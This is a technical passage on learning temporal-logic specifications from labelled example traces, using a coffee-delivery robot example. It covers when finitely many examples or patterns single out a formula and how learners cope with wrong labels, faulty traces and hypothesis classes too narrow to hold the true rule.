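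LtlTalk needs so few questions partly because it assumes that the demonstrator stops as soon as the task is complete. The program therefore labels every shorter beginning of the run as negative. For the robot's run {coffee}{office}, it labels {coffee} as negative, so nobody has to demonstrate a bad run. Without this assumption, LtlTalk found the right formula in only 16 of the 50 runs.

### When the questions can end

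A learner can be certain of its answer only if the labels have ruled out every other formula in the class, apart from equivalent ones. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, by Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), points out that learning from label questions alone therefore requires a finite set of labelled examples that does this. Without a size limit, as noted earlier, such a set usually doesn't exist.

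One of their examples needs only F and "and". Suppose coffee and office must be true at the same step, so the right formula is F(coffee ∧ office). Its competitors require the two to alternate:

F(coffee ∧ F(office ∧ F(coffee ∧ ...)))

Because F includes the current step, a step with both coffee and office satisfies the whole chain. A trace without such a step needs a different step for each alternation, so a chain with k alternations rejects it if it has fewer than k steps. If the longest trace in the sample has 20 steps, a chain with 21 alternations classifies the sample exactly as F(coffee ∧ office) does. The teacher can rule out that chain with a longer trace, but an even longer chain will then fit.

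Ten Cate and colleagues work out exactly which sets of operators avoid this problem on finite traces. They use a second version of "eventually", written F⁺ here, which means "at some later step" and excludes the current one. For two or more propositions, finitely many labelled traces can single out every formula only if the allowed operators all come from one row of this table:

| Allowed operators | Example | Why finitely many traces are enough |
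|---|---|---|
| F⁺, X, "and", "true" | F⁺(coffee ∧ F⁺ office) | One positive trace can limit how deeply operators are nested. |
| F, F⁺, X, "true" | X X F office | The same kind of trace limits the nesting. |
| F, "or", "true", "false" | coffee ∨ F office | There are only finitely many different meanings. |
| F, "not", "true", "false" | G not-wet | There are only finitely many different meanings. |
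| X, "not" | X not-wet | Each formula is a chain of "next" operators that ends in one condition. |
| F⁺, "not" | not F⁺ wet | Each formula simplifies to one condition or a chain of one operator that ends in a condition. |

In the first row, each nested F⁺ or X needs a later step. A trace of n + 1 steps in which every proposition is always true satisfies a formula with n nested operators, but not one with deeper nesting. A positive label for this trace therefore leaves only finitely many different formulas. Trace length doesn't limit the nesting of plain F, because a single step can satisfy any number of nested F operators.

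Outside these fragments, the learner needs a finite class, such as the coffee robot's twelve rules or all formulas up to some size. With a size limit, Fortin and colleagues show that three traces are enough to single out F(coffee ∧ office) among formulas of size at most n that form a single chain of X and F operators:

- {coffee, office}, labelled positive, rules out any formula with X, because the trace has no second step.
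- An empty step followed by {coffee, office}, also positive, rules out any condition on the first step.
- {coffee}{office}, repeated n times and labelled negative, rules out every chain that never requires both at the same step.

Any formula that is left requires both at once somewhere in the chain, and is therefore equivalent to F(coffee ∧ office).

When Roy and Huang's learner stops, it has ruled out other formulas only up to its size limit. In the experiment, the limit was based on the size of the right formula, which a real user wouldn't know. Raising the limit can bring in more formulas that fit all the labels so far, and the learner then has to start asking questions again. A robot that only has to act can stop asking sooner, once it has a plan that satisfies every remaining formula.

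A learner that commits to one formula can be right after finitely many examples, even with no limit on formula size. Ten Cate and colleagues point to an old method of Gold's, in which the learner goes through all formulas in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits. Only finitely many formulas come before the first correct one, and one trace is enough to rule out each of them. Once the sample contains these traces, the learner returns the correct formula, and further correct labels never change its answer. But it can't tell that it has reached this point, because infinitely many other formulas still fit. A learner that kept all of them would never narrow the set to one.

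### Asking about patterns

Questions about whole patterns of traces, the schematic examples described earlier, can provide certainty where single traces can't. For F(coffee ∧ office), two patterns are enough, even if the class is all of LTLf over these two propositions:

- Every run in which coffee and office are true together at some step is acceptable.
- Every run in which they are never true together is unacceptable.

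The patterns work so well here because they cover every possible run. Someone who can confirm both patterns has effectively stated the rule, so the learner has little left to infer.

In other cases, the patterns don't describe every run, and the labels of the rest depend on which formulas the class allows. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that finitely many patterns can single out any formula in the class built from propositions with F, F⁺, "and", "or", "true" and "false". Adding propositions to a run, or steps after the first, can't make a true formula in this class false, so a pattern can determine the labels of runs it doesn't describe. Two positive patterns and one negative pattern are enough to single out the formula "coffee and office together, later or at the same step wet, and later or at the same step coffee and office together again".

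Patterns can therefore identify rules about things that must happen, including their order, without a size limit. This result doesn't cover rules with "not" or U, such as never touching a wet patch or staying out of the office until the robot has coffee. Ten Cate and colleagues believe patterns aren't enough for all of LTLf, but they don't prove it.

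## Wrong labels and a class that lacks the true rule

The methods described so far delete a formula as soon as it contradicts the label on one trace. They keep the true rule if every label is correct, but a single wrong label makes them delete it. Roy and Huang assume correct labels and leave wrong ones to future work. Their learner used about 16 labels per formula when any trace was possible. If each label had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a set of 16 would contain at least one wrong label 56 per cent of the time.

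The true rule can also be missing from the start because the hypothesis class doesn't contain it. Either way, the learner continues with a set of wrong formulas, often with no sign of an error.

### One wrong label

Suppose the coffee robot's true rule is F office ∧ (not-office U coffee), so wet patches don't matter. The person who labels its runs marks {coffee}{wet}{office} as negative by mistake. The other labels are correct.

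| Trace | Label | Rules left | True rule still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}{office} | positive | 12 | yes |
| {coffee}{wet}{office} | negative (wrong) | 6 | no |
| {coffee} | negative | 3 | no |
| {wet}{coffee}{office} | positive | 0 | no |

The mislabelled run violates only G not-wet, so every rule that rejects it includes that condition. After the third trace, the remaining rules are F office ∧ G not-wet, the same with F coffee added, and the same with the ordering condition added. Nothing looks wrong at this point, because the set has shrunk from 12 to 6 to 3, as it did with the correct label. If the next run were {office}{coffee}, labelled negative, S and G would meet at the conjunction of all four conditions, and the learner would appear to have succeeded.

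The true rule accepts 310 of the 584 traces of up to three steps. The three wrong rules all reject 267 of those, so the learner would report these good traces as certainly unacceptable. All 43 traces that the three rules accept are good. A robot that follows the unanimity rule therefore becomes needlessly cautious, but it doesn't break the true rule.

A wrong positive label is more dangerous. Suppose the person labels both good runs correctly but marks the bad run {coffee} as positive. The remaining rules are "true", F coffee and the ordering condition. All three accept 70 short traces in which the robot picks up coffee but never reaches the office, so the unanimity rule would approve them.

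### What an empty set reveals

The last run in the table leaves no rule, so either a label is wrong or the class lacks the true rule, and the empty result doesn't show which.

A program can narrow down which labels might be wrong by leaving out one trace at a time and checking whether any rule fits the others. Here, if it leaves out {coffee}{office} or {coffee}, still no rule fits. If it leaves out {coffee}{wet}{office}, three rules fit again, including the true one, and if it leaves out {wet}{coffee}{office}, the three wrong ones fit again. The person therefore only has to recheck two labels. Sebag (1994), in *Using Constraints to Building Version Spaces*, represents negative examples as constraints on the search and notes that these constraints also help detect erroneous examples.

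Both suspect labels could be right, though. Perhaps the person doesn't mind the robot crossing a wet patch on the way to the machine, but does mind afterwards, because it might slip and spill the coffee. That rule needs the condition G(coffee → G not-wet), which isn't one of the robot's four. The formula F office ∧ G(coffee → G not-wet) fits every label in the table. If the person confirms both labels, the class is too narrow.

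Collapse can come late because it requires a trace that all the remaining formulas misclassify. In the example, that trace must be a good run that crosses a wet patch. Such a run would take about two more runs to appear on average if all short traces were equally likely, and fifty if only one run in fifty were of this kind. A robot that acts on what it has learned avoids wet patches, so it may never produce such a run. A larger class delays collapse further because more wrong formulas can fit the same labels.

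### Questions that never expose the error

A learner with a fixed class of formulas can't rule out all of them if it asks only about traces on which two remaining formulas disagree, because any answer agrees with one of the two.

After the wrong label, all three of the robot's remaining rules reject every run that crosses a wet patch, so the learner never asks about such a run. It asks about {office} and {office}{coffee}, gets two correct answers, and stops with one rule left, which is wrong.

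To find the mistake, the learner needs labels for some traces on which the remaining formulas agree. Random test runs can provide these, and one good run across a wet patch would be enough here. The learner can also repeat some earlier questions, which catches slips but not a misunderstanding that the person would repeat.

### Wrong hints

Roy and Huang tested wrong hints rather than wrong labels, but both can exclude the true rule in a similar way. Hints about the type of problem either reordered the rival formulas or restricted the search, while hints that gave a specific requirement always restricted it. The table shows how often the learner found the right formula when it compared all rivals, with the average number of labels in brackets.

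| Hint | Use | Free traces | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 of 100 (16.2) | 80 of 80 (12.5) |
| Wrong type of problem | Reorder rivals | 100 of 100 (15.7) | 80 of 80 (12.6) |
| Wrong type of problem | Restrict the search | 74 of 100 (13.7) | 43 of 80 (8.8) |
| Wrong requirement | Restrict the search | 58 of 100 (15.1) | not reported |

If a hint restricts the search to a class that lacks the true formula, the learner recovers only when no formula in that class fits the labels, because it moves to a wider class only then. As long as some wrong formula fits, the learner stays in the class, and its questions compare only formulas from it. This failure can be mistaken for efficiency, because runs with a wrong hint about the type of problem used fewer labels on average than runs without hints.

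Some failures are mild, such as the run mentioned earlier that returned F G a instead of G F a. For each target, Roy and Huang chose a wrong requirement that excluded as few acceptable short traces as possible. A person's mistake could be much larger, but a badly wrong hint would probably be easier to detect, because it would be more likely to empty the restricted class.

A user who isn't sure of a hint should let it only reorder rivals. Alternatively, the learner can use the hint to restrict the search, then compare its answer with rivals from the full class before stopping. If somebody has wrongly told the coffee robot to avoid wet patches, this comparison leads to a question about a run like {coffee}{wet}{office}. The extra questions may need as many labels as the hint saved.

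### Learners that can fit any labels

A learner that searches all of LTLf for a smallest formula that fits the data will always find one, unless the same trace has both labels. Without such a conflict, the only sign of a wrong label is a larger formula, and even that may not appear.

Adding {office}{coffee}, labelled negative, to the four traces in the first table gives five traces. If all the labels are correct, the smallest consistent formulas have size 3. One is X F office, which requires the robot to be in the office at some point after the first step. With the wrong label, the smallest size is 4. One such formula is not-office ∧ X not-wet, which says that the robot doesn't start in the office and isn't on a wet patch at the second step. This isn't a sensible rule for delivering coffee, but it fits all five labels, and one extra node is little sign that a label is wrong.

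The effect is clearer in larger samples. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, took 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces and flipped up to 5 per cent of the labels in each. With a limit of 15 minutes per sample, Neider and Gavran's exact learner timed out on 36 of the original samples and 124 of the altered ones. The average size of the formulas it found rose from 3.76 to 5.96, even though this average excludes the samples that timed out. A slow search or a long formula can therefore be a sign of wrong labels, but a complicated rule also produces both.

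### Allowing a fixed share of mistakes

Gaglione and colleagues let the user set the share of traces that a formula may misclassify, and return a smallest formula within that limit. They adapt the solver encoding described earlier so that correct classification of each trace becomes an optional, weighted constraint, while the constraints that define a well-formed formula and its truth values stay mandatory. For each formula size, a MaxSAT solver then finds a formula that meets all the mandatory constraints and maximizes the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies.

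| Mistakes allowed | Timeouts, original labels | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average size, original labels | Average size, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (exact learner) | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| 5% | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

The tolerant learner finishes more often, and the flipped labels barely change the size of its formulas. But its formulas are also smaller than the exact learner's when all the labels are correct. Some of this difference may be because the averages cover different samples. Tolerance can also remove parts of the true rule, because a condition that matters in only a few runs looks just like noise.

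The problem is worst when one label is rare. If a sample has 95 good runs and 5 bad ones, a 5 per cent error limit lets the learner return "true". Gaglione and colleagues give the opposite example, in which 1 good run and 99 bad ones make "false" the smallest formula within a 10 per cent limit. In a faster version based on decision trees, they give the good runs and the bad runs equal total weight, so "true" has an error of 50 per cent however few bad runs there are.

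Scarlet also accepts an error limit. Raha and colleagues compared it with the MaxSAT learner on 256 samples, at limits of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and found Scarlet faster. In Neider and Roy's comparison of LTL learners, five of the twelve entries tolerate noise, and all five return a single formula.

The same idea works for a whole version space. The program counts each formula's mistakes and deletes a formula once its count exceeds a limit e, rather than after one mistake. If at most e labels are wrong, the true rule stays in the set, so unanimous verdicts remain reliable.

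If each rule is allowed one mistake, six rules remain after the four labels in the first table. All six require F office, and three also require G not-wet. A negative label for {office}{coffee} leaves only the true rule and the true rule with G not-wet added. One more good run across a wet patch leaves only the true rule, despite the wrong label.

If the formulas are stored in a list, allowing up to e mistakes takes only one counter per formula. This is harder for conjunctions because Haussler's two steps test only for an exact fit. A program could leave out each possible set of e traces in turn and test the rest, but with 100 traces and five mistakes there are about 75 million such sets.

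The limit should also be higher than the expected number of wrong labels. If each of 100 labels has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, more than five will be wrong 38 per cent of the time, and a limit of five would then delete the true rule. Raising the limit to ten reduces that risk to about 1 per cent. But the learner then can't delete a wrong formula until it has made 11 mistakes, so it needs many more labels.

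### Keeping formulas that nearly fit

Sometimes the label is right but the trace is wrong, for instance because a sensor missed the robot's arrival at the office. *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* (Hirsh, 1990) considers data in which a small change to the description of any faulty example would make it correct. The learner then also keeps rules that would fit an example if its description changed slightly.

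*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) makes this part of a more general method, incremental version-space merging. The learner builds a separate set of rules for each piece of information and intersects these sets. For a possibly faulty example, the set contains every rule that correctly classifies either the example or one of its near neighbours. The method can use any set of rules that S and G can represent, however the learner obtained it.

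For the coffee robot, suppose a neighbour is a trace that differs in one proposition at one step. The run {coffee}{wet}{office} has nine neighbours. One of them has an empty last step, so the robot never reaches the office. The true rule rejects this neighbour, so the method keeps the rule even though the run was wrongly labelled negative. The method can therefore tolerate some wrong labels as well as faulty traces.

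However, 11 of the 12 rules now survive all four labels, and only the rule "true" is excluded. A trace removes a rule only if no single change to the trace would make the rule agree with the label. For example, a good run that crosses two wet patches would remove every rule with G not-wet. The true rule is certain to survive only if every faulty example lies within the chosen distance of a correct one, but a larger distance makes each label less informative.

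It also takes more computation. A trace of 20 steps with three propositions has 1,830 neighbours if up to two values may be wrong. Hong and Tseng (1997) point out in *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data* that the running time of Hirsh's method depends on the number of neighbours and the size of the boundary sets.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) applies a similar idea to temporal formulas. It groups each observed trace with all traces that differ from it in at most k values, then looks for a small formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in each group. The formula may fail on up to a fixed share of the groups.

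In one set of tests, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of the four tests, the program returned a rule that the room must be occupied whenever the air conditioning is on, which reverses the relationship and leaves out the temperature. It took 6.5 to 73 seconds, while a learner that tolerates only wrong labels took at most 2.3 seconds when given the same list of propositions to include. The program never returned the true formula in these tests or in six others, although Fahim and colleagues judge its answers closer to the truth overall. Because it returns only one formula, it doesn't show which others fit the uncertain data.

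### Lowering weights instead of deleting

A learner can also treat each label as evidence rather than proof. In *Classifier Learning from Noisy Data as Probabilistic Evidence Combination*, Norton and Hirsh use what is known about the noise to find the most probable rule.

Suppose each of the coffee robot's labels has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the twelve rules start with equal weights. Each time a rule misclassifies a trace, its weight falls by a factor of 9 relative to a rule that classifies the trace correctly. After the four labels in the first table, the true rule and five others each have a probability of 0.15. A negative label for {office}{coffee} raises the true rule's probability to 0.37, and another good run across a wet patch raises it to 0.66.

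No rule is ever eliminated, including the true one. A unanimous verdict would require all twelve rules to agree, so the robot has to act on their weights instead, for instance by tolerating a fixed risk. Its guarantee is now only a probability, which depends on the assumed error rate and the starting weights. If the assumed error rate were 1 per cent, each mismatch between a rule and a label would divide that rule's weight by 99, so one wrong label would be much harder to overcome.

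Hong and Tseng offer a simpler scoring method. A label can have any certainty from −1 (definitely negative) to 1 (definitely positive), and each rule's score depends on the labels it fits. To limit the work, their program keeps only the highest-scoring rules in S and G. Unlike Hirsh's method, theirs doesn't need a known bound on the errors, and it was equally accurate (96 per cent) on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers. But it can discard the true rule when that rule's score is temporarily low.

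### Widening the class in stages

If the class lacks the true rule, the learner has to add formulas. It can wait until no formula in the class fits the data, but the experiments with wrong hints show that a class without the true rule can still contain a formula that fits. Roy and Huang's default search by size is safer because it continues to larger formulas even after smaller ones fit, but its guarantee still depends on correct labels.

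Widening the class can also make a wrong label harder to find. If the coffee robot responds to the collapse by adding G(coffee → G not-wet) to its list of conditions, it finds rules that fit all four labels. It then avoids wet patches whenever it carries coffee, although nobody wanted that. It should ask the person to check the two suspect labels before it adds anything.

Tolerating mistakes can hide the fact that the class lacks the true rule. If the person does care about spills, all four labels are correct and none of the twelve rules is right. A learner that allows one mistake still keeps the six rules that each misclassify exactly one label, and so treats a correct label as noise. Rechecking the labels helps here too, because the learner should delete any rule that misclassifies a confirmed label, however many mistakes it otherwise allows. Confirming both suspect labels removes all six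 rules, which shows that the learner needs a wider class.
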